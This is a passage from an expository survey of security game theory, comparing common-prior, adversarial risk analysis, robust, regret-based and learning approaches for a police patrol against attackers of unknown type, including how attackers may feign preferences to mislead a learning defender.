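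This theorem can also count against the assumption. Related results imply that people with a common prior should not trade shares merely because they disagree about the shares' value, since an offer to trade is a sign of what the other side knows. Hédoin points out that people do trade on such disagreements, and that sports fans with much the same information bet against each other.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. Economists can already explain any behaviour by choosing strange enough preferences, so the common objection that freely differing priors would let them do the same doesn't justify treating the two differently. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also rejects the claim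 that anything can happen once priors differ. In the patrol game, the police already allow for groups with very different aims, so it seems arbitrary to insist that every group must share the police's prior.

#### Gul's question about the earlier stage

In 1987 Aumann argued that anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world must accept equilibrium. He proved that rational players with a common prior over everything relevant, including their own choices, will play a correlated equilibrium. This generalises Nash equilibrium by letting players act on private signals that may be related, and no player gains by ignoring their own signal.

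The economist Faruk Gul replied in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that there are two ways to understand the prior, and that neither supports Aumann's claim. The prior could describe what the players believed before they had any private information, but Bayesian theory does not require those beliefs to have been the same. Alternatively, the prior could just be a convenient way to write down the players' current beliefs about each other. In that case there was no earlier stage, and it is unclear what it would mean for the players to have agreed at one.

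Aumann answered that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He assumed that people with the same information have the same probabilities and update by Bayes' rule, and showed that a common prior follows. Hédoin considers this defence close to circular, because the first assumption already contains most of what Aumann wanted to prove. I think Hédoin is right to doubt the defence when it is applied to a police force and a criminal group, which have probably never had the same information about anything important.

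#### Better reasons to expect agreement

Two sides that watch the same events for long enough may come to similar beliefs whatever they thought at first. Police and criminals in one city read the same news and know many of the same streets, so they may roughly agree about how common major groups are. This argument is weakest for a group that has just arrived.

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, tried to derive a common prior instead of assuming one. They started from the idea that rational people don't let others make money from them at no risk. A ticket that pays $1 if an event happens is worth 40 cents to someone who gives the event a probability of 0.4 and 70 cents to someone who gives it 0.7. A bookmaker can buy the ticket from the first person for 45 cents, sell it to the second for 65 cents, and keep 20 cents whether or not the event happens.

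Nau and McCardle treat each player's choice of action as a willingness to bet that it will do better than the alternatives. They prove that an outcome gives an outside bookmaker no risk-free profit exactly when it can occur in some correlated equilibrium. Players who avoid being exploited as a group therefore act as if they had a common prior. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* extends the argument to games with hidden types, assuming that the players learn each other's probabilities and utilities from the bets they accept.

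No one seems able to act as bookmaker between the police and a gang. A gang would not reveal its aims by betting on them, and the two sides could hold incompatible beliefs for years without anyone profiting from the difference.

Some results suggest that assuming a common prior is less harmful than it seems. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* measures how far players are from having a common prior and shows that this distance cannot grow as they get more information. If the distance is small, it cannot be common knowledge that they all expect to gain much from a bet. Theorists have also proved that if players have different priors but agree on which states are possible, a model with a common prior can match their beliefs up to any finite level. This may not be enough, because behaviour can depend on beliefs at every level, as it does in the email game.

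### Adversarial risk analysis

Police who use only their own probabilities still have to get them from somewhere. In 2009 David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a method called adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender simulates the attacker's decision. With secret patrols in the two-district game, it works like this:

1. The police write down their own decision problem. To solve it, they need the probability that each type strikes each district.
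2. They write down the group's problem as they understand it. A minor group strikes district 1 if it thinks the coverage there is below 3/4, and a major group does so if it thinks the coverage is below 1/3.
3. They assign probabilities to everything in the group's problem that they don't know. The group is major with probability 0.4, and the police might consider every estimate of the coverage from 0 to 1 equally likely.
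4. They draw a type and an estimate at random, work out where that group would strike, and repeat this thousands of times. About 75 percent of minor groups and 33 percent of major groups choose district 1.
5. They choose the patrol with the lowest expected loss. Leaving district 1 unpoliced costs 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/3 × 4 = 0.98, and leaving district 2 unpoliced costs 1.22. The car therefore goes to district 2 every night.

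The expected loss of 0.98 is lower than the equilibrium loss of 1.1, and the police have not assumed that the group knows their prior. But their patrol is now predictable, which is safe only if the group is guessing.

#### Where the regress returns

Harsanyi's regress returns in the third step. The game theorist Roger Myerson pointed out in 1991 that to predict the other players, you may need to imagine yourself in their position, and then you find that they are trying to predict you. If the group has anticipated the police's analysis, it will strike district 1, and the car should go there. If the group has anticipated that too, the car should go back to district 2.

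Analysts have to cut this chain off somewhere. The example assumes that every estimate of the coverage is equally likely. Analysts can instead assign probabilities to different depths of reasoning. Suppose the police think there is a 50 percent chance that the group is guessing, a 30 percent chance that it has anticipated their first answer, and a 20 percent chance that it has anticipated their second. The expected loss is then 1.15 if district 1 is unpoliced and 1.05 if district 2 is, so the car goes to district 1. If the first two probabilities are 60 and 20 percent instead, the car goes to district 2.

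Defenders of equilibrium can fairly object that these percentages are no easier to justify than a common prior. Coverage of 1/3 also has the advantage of remaining a best response when the group anticipates it. The best reply is that real groups probably don't reason all the way to an equilibrium, and police who have some evidence of how far a group reasons should use it.

#### When the police move first

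If the group can see the coverage, the regress disappears. Adversarial risk analysis then amounts to the Bayesian commitment of the second view, except that its users tend to put probabilities on more of the attacker's payoffs.

Treating an uncertain payoff as known can noticeably increase the defender's losses. Suppose the police are unsure how much a major group gains from an unpoliced strike in district 2, and consider 1.5, 2 and 3 equally likely. If they assume 2, they choose x = 1/3 and expect to lose 0.93. But a group that gains only 1.5 would strike district 1 at that coverage, so the police lose 1.11 on average. The best commitment is x = 0.4, at which all three kinds of major group strike district 2 and the police lose 1.0 on average.

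### Planning for the worst type

Robust planning drops the single prior and requires only a list of possible attacker types. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015) argue in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that in many real security problems nobody can supply a probability for each type.

Let L(x, θ) be the police's expected loss when type θ sees the coverage x and responds to it. The worst-case loss of a defence is the largest L(x, θ) over all types, and the worst-case defence minimises this loss. In the two-district game, a major group does more damage than a minor one at any sensible coverage, so the police should plan for a major group by choosing x = 1/3, which limits their expected loss to at most 4/3.

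The worst-case defence can lose more than necessary if major groups are rare. When "major" has a probability of 0.1, it loses 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4/3 = 0.733 on average, while the best defence for that prior, x = 3/4, loses 0.525.

The worst-case defence also depends heavily on which types are on the list. If an analyst adds a third type, which wants the same things as a minor group but inflicts a loss of 20 on the police with each unpoliced strike, the worst-case defence moves to x = 3/4. This happens even if everyone agrees that only one group in a thousand is of this type. Against the original two types, with the probability of "major" at 0.4, the police then lose 1.35 on average instead of 0.93. A planner who leaves the third type off the list because it is too unlikely is making a judgement about probability, which robust planning was supposed to avoid.

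### Minimax regret

Regret is a less pessimistic criterion. The regret of a defence against a type is the loss beyond what the police would have suffered if they had known the type:

regret(x, θ) = L(x, θ) − the lowest possible loss against θ

The lowest possible losses are 1/4 against a minor group and 4/3 against a major one. Between x = 1/3 and x = 3/4, a minor group strikes district 1 and a major group strikes district 2, so the regrets are

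(1 − x) − 1/4 = 3/4 − x for a minor group, and

4x − 4/3 for a major group.

The first falls as x rises, and the second grows. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, at x = 5/12, and the regret there is 1/3. The table compares this defence with the other two:

| Coverage of district 1 | Loss if minor | Loss if major | Largest regret | Average loss if "major" has probability 0.4 | Average loss if it has probability 0.1 |
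|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (worst-case) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 5/12 (minimax-regret) | 0.58 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| 3/4 (best against a minor group) | 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.35 | 0.53 |

The minimax-regret defence is not the best for either prior, but it is never very bad. It also has a practical advantage over x = 1/3 because it gives a major group a clear reason to prefer district 2 instead of relying on a tie.

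One objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options is best. Suppose the police could hire guards for the shopping street, which would cut their loss to 0 against a minor group but raise it to 4 against a major one. The guards have a maximum regret of 8/3, so the police would not hire them. But the option reduces the lowest possible loss against a minor group to 0, which increases the regret of every other defence against that type. The best coverage therefore shifts from 5/12 to 7/15, even though the police don't hire the guards.

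Defenders of the prior also answer that the regret planner does have a prior. At a prior of 0.2, every coverage from 1/3 to 3/4 is equally good, so a Bayesian could choose the minimax-regret defence of 5/12. Knowing the type would also save the police the most at this prior, and the saving equals the regret of 1/3. Similarly, the worst-case defence is the best one for police who are certain that the group is major.

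A robust planner can accept all this and still see a difference, because the 0.2 comes from the payoffs and nobody has to claim that a fifth of groups are major. But if the police have good evidence that the true share is closer to 0.1 or 0.4, the regret criterion does not use it.

### A set of priors

Distributionally robust commitment is a compromise for police who know something about the probabilities but not enough to settle on one prior. They choose a set M of plausible priors and then the defence that minimises

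the largest value, over all μ in M, of Σ_θ μ(θ) × L(x, θ)

If M contains one prior, this is the Bayesian commitment. If M contains every possible prior, it is the worst-case defence.

In the two-district game, the worst prior in the set is the one with the highest probability of "major". Police who think this probability is between 0.05 and 0.15 should plan for 0.15 and choose x = 3/4. If they think it is between 0.1 and 0.3, they should plan for 0.3 and choose x = 1/3. The coverage jumps when the top of the range passes 0.2, as it does when a Bayesian's prior passes 0.2. The top of the range is also debatable, though the police may find it easier to agree that the probability is at most 0.3 than that it is exactly 0.2.

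#### Convex risk measures

Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, uses a smoother version of the same idea. The planner considers every prior but applies a penalty to those far from the best estimate. In the main example, the entropic risk measure, the score of a defence in terms of losses is

(1/a) × ln Σ_θ μ(θ) × exp(a × L(x, θ))

where a measures aversion to risk. The exponential gives extra weight to large losses. As a approaches zero the score becomes the ordinary average, and as a grows it approaches the worst case.

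Sinha applies this to uncertainty about the environment, such as where animals will be when poachers arrive, but the formula also works for unknown types. If "major" has probability 0.1 in the two-district game, the police minimise 0.9 × exp(a(1 − x)) + 0.1 × exp(4ax) for coverages between 1/3 and 3/4. Setting the slope to zero gives x = 0.2 + 0.162/a. The police choose x = 3/4 if a is below about 0.3, 0.52 if a = 0.5, 0.36 if a = 1, and 1/3 if a is above about 1.2.

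Coverage now changes gradually, which many police chiefs would probably prefer to a sudden jump. But someone has to choose the parameter a, which is harder to explain to them than a probability.

### What the tests compared

Qian and colleagues tested a robust defence against attackers who are risk-averse to an unknown degree. They cite research finding that terrorist groups are risk-averse because their planners have limited resources, even if the people who carry out the attacks are willing to die.

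In one example, a single guard has two targets to protect. Under the standard commitment, the guard protects the first target 40 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, which leaves a risk-neutral attacker indifferent between them. A risk-averse attacker prefers the first, which offers a smaller gain with better odds. If the defender loses 100 from a successful attack there, the defender's average payoff is −59.6, whereas guarding the first target all the time would have limited the loss to 1.

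Their main experiments averaged results over 20 randomly generated games, each with 50 targets. The robust defence did best, followed by a defence that lets each of the attacker's payoffs vary within a range, and then by a maximin defence, which assumes that the attacker strikes wherever it hurts the defender most. The standard commitment did worst. The attacker chose from the targets that some risk-averse attacker would choose, and the order was the same whether it picked the one worst for the defender or picked at random.

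The first result is unsurprising, because the robust defence maximises exactly that score. The second is more informative, but neither test included the natural comparison, a Bayesian defence with a prior over degrees of risk aversion. Such a prior may not be hard to find, since one study that Qian and colleagues cite estimates Al Qaeda's risk aversion from a decade of attacks. When the two sides' payoffs were exactly opposed, all four defences did equally well.

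Sinha's test used 1,592 GPS readings from elephants in Lobéké National Park, grouped into ten areas that two patrols could protect against poachers. Sinha planned the patrols using the earliest 70 percent of the readings and scored them on the rest, after letting the poachers adapt to the new data. Planning for risk aversion did essentially no worse than planning as if both sides were risk-neutral. It helped most when the poachers were very risk-averse and each patrol could visit only one area, and made almost no difference when patrols could visit several. This is encouraging, but the test provides little evidence about defending against an attacker of unknown type, because the defender knew how risk-averse the poachers were and was uncertain only about where the elephants would be.

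In *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, De Nittis and Gatti (2018) studied a defender who does not know how many attacks are coming. Their motivating case is the November 2015 Paris attacks, where three of the sites were within about 1,150 metres of each other. A patrol that rushes to the first alarm may leave the next target unguarded. De Nittis and Gatti considered a Bayesian game unsuitable because it would need a separate branch for every possible number of attackers, and the game was already very large.

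They proved that a defender who misjudges the number by one, in either direction, can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what a correct guess would have earned. They think the difference between the two payoffs is a fairer measure, and it grows with the size of the error. They also found that a defender with no information about the number can, by randomising, guarantee twice as large a share of the fully informed payoff as any fixed rule can.

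## The fourth view: learn the type from repeated contact

On the fourth view, the police start with a rough estimate of what the group wants and correct it as they observe the group's attacks. A police force that has faced a group twenty times should know more about the group's aims than one that has never met it. The second and third views make no use of this experience, because they settle the defence before the group acts, using a prior, a set of priors or a list of types that doesn't change once the attacks begin.

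### What one strike reveals

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. If the police see a strike in district j, the new probability of type θ is

μ(θ | j) = μ(θ) × τ(j | θ) / Σ_θ′ μ(θ′) × τ(j | θ′)

where τ(j | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that type θ strikes district j. Hu and colleagues' dispatch model went wrong by putting the size of an action here instead.

In the equilibrium with secret patrols in the two-district game, a minor group always strikes district 1 and a major group does so with probability 5/16. The probability that the group is minor and strikes district 1 is 0.6, and the probability that it is major and strikes district 1 is 0.4 × 5/16 = 0.125. After a strike in district 1, the probability that the group is major therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.125/0.725, or about 0.17. A strike in district 2 raises it to 1, because a minor group never strikes there.

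The fall from 0.4 to 0.17 matters because the best defence changes at 0.2. If the police expect to meet the same group again, a single strike in district 1 seems to justify raising coverage there from 1/3 to 3/4.

How much the police learn also depends on their own patrols. If the group can see the coverage, a single strike is enough in theory to reveal the group's type, but only when x is between 1/3 and 3/4, where the two types attack different districts.

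Real groups are less regular. Suppose that x = 0.4 and that each type goes to its less attractive district one night in ten, perhaps because of a roadblock. A major group is nine times as likely as a minor one to strike district 2, so each strike there multiplies the odds of "major" by nine. Two such strikes raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.9, and a prior of 0.4 to 0.98. Two analysts who began with these priors would now nearly agree, which is the main attraction of learning.

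The police can learn a group's type this way only if they meet the same group again. If a new group arrives every night, Monday's strike doesn't reveal what Tuesday's group wants, but it does improve the police's estimate of how common each type is. The police also can't trust a returning group's strikes as much, because the group has a reason to hide its type. A group that will be gone tomorrow has no such reason, so it strikes wherever it gains most.

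### New attackers every night

Suppose that 40 percent of the groups passing through a city are major, but the police don't know this. After each strike, detectives find out which type the group was, and the police plan the next night as if the share of major groups so far were the true one. This raises their average loss only if that share falls below 0.2, in which case they choose x = 3/4 and lose 1.35 on average instead of 0.93. The chance of this is about 7 percent after 9 nights and just over 1 percent after 24.

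Learning is slower when the true share is close to 0.2. If it is 0.22, the police need about 400 nights before the typical error in their estimate falls to 0.02. But choosing the wrong defence adds only 0.04 a night to their losses, so even 400 wrong choices would add about 17 to the roughly 320 they would have lost anyway.

Theorists measure this extra loss by the regret, which is the defender's total loss over T nights minus the total loss under the best single defence for the true probabilities. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to √T, because the mistakes that take longest to correct also add the least loss per night. Quadrupling the number of nights then doubles the total regret and halves the average per night.

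#### Many gangs at once

The problem looks much harder with several gangs. Personnat and colleagues assume that the defender knows what each type of attacker wants but not how likely each type is. If each of n gangs can be one of K types, there are Kⁿ combinations. For 20 gangs that may each be minor or major, the police would seem to need about a million probabilities.

If the gangs' types are independent and the police learn them after each round, they can estimate each gang's probabilities separately and multiply. The regret then grows in proportion to √(nKT) instead of √(KⁿT). For the 20 gangs, nK is 40. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and there is one round a night, then, ignoring constant factors, average regret under the first bound falls to 0.1 after 4,000 nights, or about eleven years. Under the second, it would take about 287,000 years.

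Personnat and colleagues also found that correlation does much less damage than the second bound suggests. The police can choose the defence that would have done best against the combinations of types seen so far. If the defender has L pure strategies and each attacker has A actions, this method's regret is at most proportional to √(L × T × log(nKAT)), even if the types are correlated in complicated ways. The number of gangs appears only inside the logarithm.

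The explanation is that the possible defences divide into regions within which no type changes its target, such as the three in the two-district game. If 20 gangs each choose between two districts and each has two types, there are at most 40 boundary points, one for each type of each gang, and so at most 41 regions. The gangs have 2⁴⁰ combined plans, or about a trillion, but nearly all of them are never best responses, whatever the coverage.

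Because the expected loss is linear within each region, the police only need to know how much each defence would lose on average, which they can estimate for all defences at once from past nights. They can estimate these losses well even if their estimate of the joint distribution of types is poor.

These bounds are less helpful when the defender has many pure strategies. With 50 districts and 10 cars, L is about ten billion, and √(nKT) is the better guarantee. The method for independent types learns quickly, but the time it takes to compute the defence still grows with Kⁿ, because the method multiplies the separate estimates back into a full table.

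#### When the police see only the strikes

Detectives often won't find out who was behind a strike. If the police see only where each strike happened, a night at one coverage reveals the average loss of other coverages in the same region, but may reveal nothing about coverages in other regions. The police therefore have to try each region, including some that turn out badly.

Personnat and colleagues treat the regions like slot machines with unknown odds. The police, as the defender, give each region an optimistic score, its estimated payoff plus a margin that shrinks the more often they try it. They then choose the region with the highest score. A region they have hardly tried keeps a large margin, so they return to it until they have good evidence that it is worse.

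The regret still grows roughly as √T, but it now depends on the square root of the number of regions, not on the square root of that number's logarithm as it does with known types. The difference is modest for 41 regions. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of districts, and nobody knows whether any method can avoid the resulting growth in regret.

#### Attackers in an awkward order

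All of this assumes that chance draws each night's types from fixed probabilities. In 2015 Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the types arrive in any order, even one chosen to confuse the defender. They measured regret against the best single defence in hindsight. According to Chen and colleagues, this regret grows over T nights as √T when the defender learns each type and as T^(2/3) when it has less information, because the method has to keep setting aside nights for experiments. Over 1,000 nights, these rates give about 32 and 100, ignoring constant factors. A 2025 method by Balcan and others reduced the T^(2/3) rate to √T × log T.

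Chen and colleagues removed the logarithm and allowed the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each can strike to change from night to night. Their defender sees only the combined result of a night's attacks but still learns efficiently, because it can work out the average loss of every candidate defence from the average losses of a few. In the two-district game, for example, the average loss at x = 3/4 is 2.5 times the loss at x = 1/2 minus 1.5 times the loss at x = 1/3, whatever the mix of groups. If major groups make up 40 percent, that is 2.5 × 1.1 − 1.5 × 0.933 = 1.35. Police could estimate the loss at x = 3/4 by trying only the two safer coverages.

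#### When the police don't know what the types want

That calculation uses the groups' payoffs, which the police may not know. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* studies a defender who knows neither the probabilities of the types nor their payoffs. If the defender sees only the attackers' actions, no method can guarantee a useful result. For payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the worst-case regret is on the order of 2⁶⁴.

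In the proof, every type behaves as the defender wishes inside one tiny region of defences, and everywhere else the defender sees the same response. The defender can only search, and there may be 2⁶⁴ places to look. Patrol games are probably much easier, since more coverage of a district normally makes it less attractive to attackers, and police can tell from a strike which way to adjust.

If the defender also learns each attacker's type after the fact, regret of about √T is possible again, provided that the defender has only a few pure strategies. In each stage of the method, the defender estimates how common each type is, maps how the common types respond to different defences, and discards clearly inferior defences. It then halves the margin of error and repeats. It leaves rare types until later, because mapping their responses would take too many rounds and ignoring them does little harm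 on average. That delay might not suit a police force worried about one rare but very dangerous group.

Arrests and confessions are thus more useful than a longer list of crime locations. The approach also assumes that attackers are myopic, meaning each strikes wherever it gains most that night. This assumption is reasonable for groups passing through, but much less so for a group that intends to stay.

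### A group with a reputation to manage

For a lasting group, theorists use perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Every player's choice must be optimal at every point in the game, given that player's beliefs at that point, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply after an event that had zero probability in the equilibrium, such as a strike in a district that no type was expected to attack. The definition does not specify beliefs after such an event, and an equilibrium may depend on which beliefs the analyst chooses.

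In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently, so the police learn which one they face. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike and the police learn nothing about which one they face. Other equilibria fall in between, with a type sometimes revealing itself.

Suppose the police face the same group on two nights. On the first night, they set the coverage of district 1 at 1/3. The police see only which district the group strikes, then choose a new coverage, which the group sees before striking again. The group cares equally about both nights.

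If the types separated, a minor group would strike district 1 on the first night and a major one district 2. The police would respond with x = 3/4 after a strike in district 1 and x = 1/3 after one in district 2. The table adds up what each type would earn over the two nights:

| First strike | Next coverage of district 1 | Minor group's total | Major group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 3/4 | 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 | 0.67 + 1.5 = 2.17 |
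| District 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 + 2 = 2.33 | 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33 |

A major group expects 2/3 in either district on the first night, so it loses nothing by striking district 1. The police then take it for a minor group and move the car to the shopping street, and the next night the group earns 1.5 at the warehouses instead of 2/3. A major group would therefore never reveal itself, so full separation fails.

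Suppose instead that a major group strikes district 1 on the first night with probability s. A minor group always strikes there, so after a strike on district 1 the probability that the group is major is 0.4s/(0.6 + 0.4s), which equals 0.2 when s = 3/8. If s were below 3/8, the police would move to x = 3/4, and every major group would want to strike district 1. That would make s equal 1, so s cannot be below 3/8. If s is 3/8 or more, the police can keep x = 1/3. A major group then earns 2/3 on the second night wherever it struck on the first, so it has no reason to change.

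Every s from 3/8 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium. At s = 1 the types pool and no attacker strikes district 2, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the police should believe if one does. This equilibrium holds only if they would then think a major group reasonably likely.

In all these equilibria the police keep the same coverage on the second night, whatever they saw on the first. The concealment also raises their first-night loss to between 1.13 and 1.47, compared with 0.93 if major groups always struck district 2, because a major group that strikes district 1 meets the patrol less often. Major groups gain nothing from concealing their type, since they earn 2/3 a night, as they would if the police knew it. The minor group benefits, earning 2 on the second night instead of 0.75, because the police can no longer treat a strike in district 1 as a sign of a minor group.

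No first-night coverage makes both types reveal themselves. A major group can conceal its type by striking district 1. At coverage x, it gives up 3x − 1 by doing so and gains 0.83 later, so it reveals itself only if x is at least 0.61. A minor group would like the police to think it is major, since they would then guard the shopping street lightly. It avoids imitating a major group only if x is at most 0.44, which is below the 0.61 needed for a major group to reveal itself.

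Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, study the same problem over any fixed number of rounds, with the defender and attacker choosing simultaneously in each. They show that a perfect Bayesian equilibrium always exists, and that in one such equilibrium both sides' strategies depend only on the attacker's past actions. Both sides can ignore the defender's past allocations because these contain no information about the attacker's type. This greatly shortens the calculation, but the number of possible attack histories still multiplies with every round, and with ten targets it reaches 10,000 before the fifth.

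In their computational experiments, a defender who took the attacks at face value suffered significant losses to a deceptive attacker, and allowing for deception drastically reduced those losses.

### Hiding a destination

A moving attacker reveals its type more gradually. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker that crosses a map towards one of two goals while a defender watches. The attacker's type is its true goal. At each step the defender adds resources to one goal and cannot move them later. The attacker therefore wants the defender to waste as many as possible on the wrong goal, but every detour gives the defender time to add more.

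In the main example, goal 1 has a prior probability of 0.6 and is 15 steps away by the shortest route. In equilibrium, an attacker heading for goal 2 always takes the same path, which at first could lead to either goal. An attacker heading for goal 1 leaves this path early with probability 1/3 and stays on it longer with probability 2/3.

Bayes' rule explains these numbers. The probability that the attacker is heading for goal 1 and stays on the shared path past the early turning is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and the probability that the attacker is heading for goal 2 is also 0.4. A defender who sees the attacker still on the shared path therefore considers the goals equally likely and has no reason to prefer either. The same thing happens in the patrol game at s = 3/8, where the major group hides just often enough to leave the police undecided between two defences.

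The defender's equilibrium strategy is to add resources to goal 1 in proportion to the new progress the attacker has just made towards it, and otherwise to goal 2. An attacker heading for goal 1 then faces at least 15 units on average whatever route it takes, as many as if the defender had known its goal from the start. Only the attacker with the less likely goal benefits from deception, and it faces just 6 units. The average at the true goal is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 6 = 11.4 units. It would be 11 if the defender assumed that attackers prefer short routes and always added resources to the more likely goal.

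The improvement is small, and on maps without obstacles the two defenders did equally well. Rostobaya and colleagues also compared two common forms of deception on random maps with obstacles. Keeping both goals plausible worked better for the attacker than heading straight for the false one, but neither worked as well as the equilibrium strategy.

### Pretending to be another type for good

In the two-night game, a major group drops the pretence on the second night, but another line of research is about attackers who never drop it. They choose a set of false preferences, act on them consistently, and benefit because the defender settles on the wrong defence.

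Suppose the police search for the coverage x of district 1 at which a group is indifferent between the districts. They start at x = 1/2, then raise x after a strike on district 1 and lower it after a strike on district 2, halving the step each time. After about seven strikes they know the indifference point to within a percentage point. Against an honest minor group they arrive at 3/4 and lose 1/4 a night.

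But a minor group can behave as if it valued the districts equally, striking district 1 when coverage there is below 1/2 and district 2 when it is above. The police then settle on x = 1/2. The group keeps striking district 1, which still fits its feigned preferences. It earns 1.5 a night instead of 0.75, and the police lose 1/2. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with the same payoffs.

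They prove that this pattern is general in security games. An attacker who can feign any preferences does best by making the defender play its maximin strategy, which is the safest strategy if the attacker strikes where the defender would lose most. The attacker can usually do this by pretending that its interests are exactly opposed to the defender's. The defender gains nothing from learning, because it could have calculated the maximin strategy without observing any attacks.

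Trying to learn the type can even leave the police worse off. Suppose a major group also feigns equal interest in the two districts, so the police again settle on x = 1/2. The group then strikes district 2, and the police lose 2 a night. Averaged over the types, they lose 1.1. If they had ignored the evidence and committed to x = 1/3, they would have lost 0.93.

Nguyen and Xu (2019) reach the same theorem in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*. They illustrate it with a defender who has one guard for three targets. Against an honest attacker, the defender covers each target with probability 1/3, the attacker strikes target 3, and both sides earn 1/3. A deceptive attacker induces the defender to cover the first two targets with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and leave target 3 unguarded. The attacker then strikes target 3 and earns 1, while the defender earns 0.

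Nguyen and Xu show that an attacker whose interests really are opposed to the defender's gains nothing by lying about its payoffs. In their simulations, attackers gained less when they could misrepresent those payoffs only slightly or at only a few targets.

Outside security games, the follower's best lie is not always to pretend that its interests are directly opposed to the leader's. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in any finite game of commitment, the follower can quickly compute false payoffs that are optimal or very nearly so. In one example, a deceptive follower gets a payoff of 1, while an honest one gets α, which can be any number between 0 and 1.

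Their analysis also shows that, however the follower answers, a leader who responds optimally to those answers gets at least the maximin payoff, because the leader could always commit to the maximin strategy instead.

### Making honesty pay

These attacks succeed because the defender always plays the best response to whatever it has learned. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) had already warned that methods for learning a follower's payoffs depend on the follower not exploiting them. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit in advance to a policy, a rule for turning what it learns into a defence.

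A slight change in coverage can be enough to deter impostors. Suppose the police announce that they will cover district 1 half the time and district 2 only 49 percent of the time against any group that appears to value the districts equally. A group that really valued them equally would now strike district 2, so an impostor would have to strike there too. A minor group would get a payoff of about 0.5 by doing this, less than the 0.75 it gets from honesty.

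Gan and colleagues score a policy by how much of the payoff against an honest attacker the defender keeps, in the worst case over all types. They give a fast method for finding the best policy when the list of possible types is finite, and under that policy no type gains by lying. When there is no such list, they suggest that the defender choose at random which of several targets to steer the attacker towards, all equally attractive to the reported type. An honest attacker loses nothing from this, but an impostor can no longer rely on being sent to the target it prefers.

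In the paper's simulations, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation when the possible types were random. When the list also included a type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, other attackers could imitate it, and the loss became large. The best policy recovered most of that loss, and the randomising policy usually did less well but still helped. A short, reliable list of types therefore itself protects the defender. If the police know that every group is either minor or major, nobody can convincingly claim to value the districts equally.

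Even then, much depends on whether the group has to keep posing as the other type. Suppose the police choose x = 3/4 for groups that seem minor and x = 1/3 for groups that seem major. A major group posing as minor would have to keep striking district 1, where it meets the patrol three nights in four and earns only 1/4. A minor group posing as major would have to keep striking district 2 and would earn 1/3. Neither group gains by posing as the other, and the police lose 0.68 on average, the same as if they had known the type from the start.

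If a group can stop pretending once the police have chosen, the policy backfires. A major group would pose as minor to get the coverage of 3/4, and a minor group would pose as major to get 1/3. No pair of coverages does better than x = 1/3 for everyone, which gives a loss of 0.93.

Police can force a group to keep up a pretence by continuing to watch it and responding when its behaviour changes. They therefore have a reason to keep updating their beliefs even after they think they know the group's type. They can also look for evidence the group does not choose to provide, such as a seized phone or a member who talks. None of the experiments on deception used real attackers, so it is unclear how often criminals consider what police will conclude when they plan their attacks.

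## Does the attacker see the defence before striking?

In the game with one patrol and two districts, the best coverage of district 1 is one night in three under both of the first two views. The police lose 1.1 on average if the group cannot see the coverage and 0.933 if it can. Police who wrongly expect the group to watch therefore still choose the right coverage, and only underestimate their losses.

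Police who wrongly think that nobody is watching run a larger risk. If coverage is exactly 1/3, a major group that has seen it is indifferent between its options and may choose the one that is worse for the police. Raising coverage to 0.4 removes the tie. It doesn't increase the police's loss against a group that doesn't watch and keeps to its equilibrium plan, because they then lose 1.1 wherever they send the car.

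The question is what each side knows, not who acts first. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, treat a game as simultaneous if neither side knows the other's decision when making its own, even if the defender acts earlier. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the gain from commitment depends entirely on the follower observing it. In Paruchuri and colleagues' small game, the coin toss that earns the leader 3.5 would earn only 1.5 if the follower could not see the commitment and kept to its usual reply.

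### When one coverage serves both cases

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* shows that the two views often agree when there is one type of attacker and it strikes one target. The defender's Nash strategies are then exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. For example, a known minor group expects 3(1 − x) in district 1 and x in district 2. The larger of these is lowest at x = 3/4, which is the right coverage under either view.

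The proof makes the game zero-sum by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so this only rescales how much the defender gains from covering each target. The attacker's equilibrium probabilities change to compensate, and the defender's coverage stays the same. In a zero-sum game, the safest defence is also an equilibrium defence.

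The defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy if any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover only part of that set. Suppose a commitment left the attacker with more than the lowest payoff the defender could hold it to. The defender could start from the coverage that achieves that lowest payoff and remove a little from the attacker's favourite targets alone, which the condition allows. Those targets would remain the attacker's favourites but have more coverage than under the original commitment, so the defender would do better.

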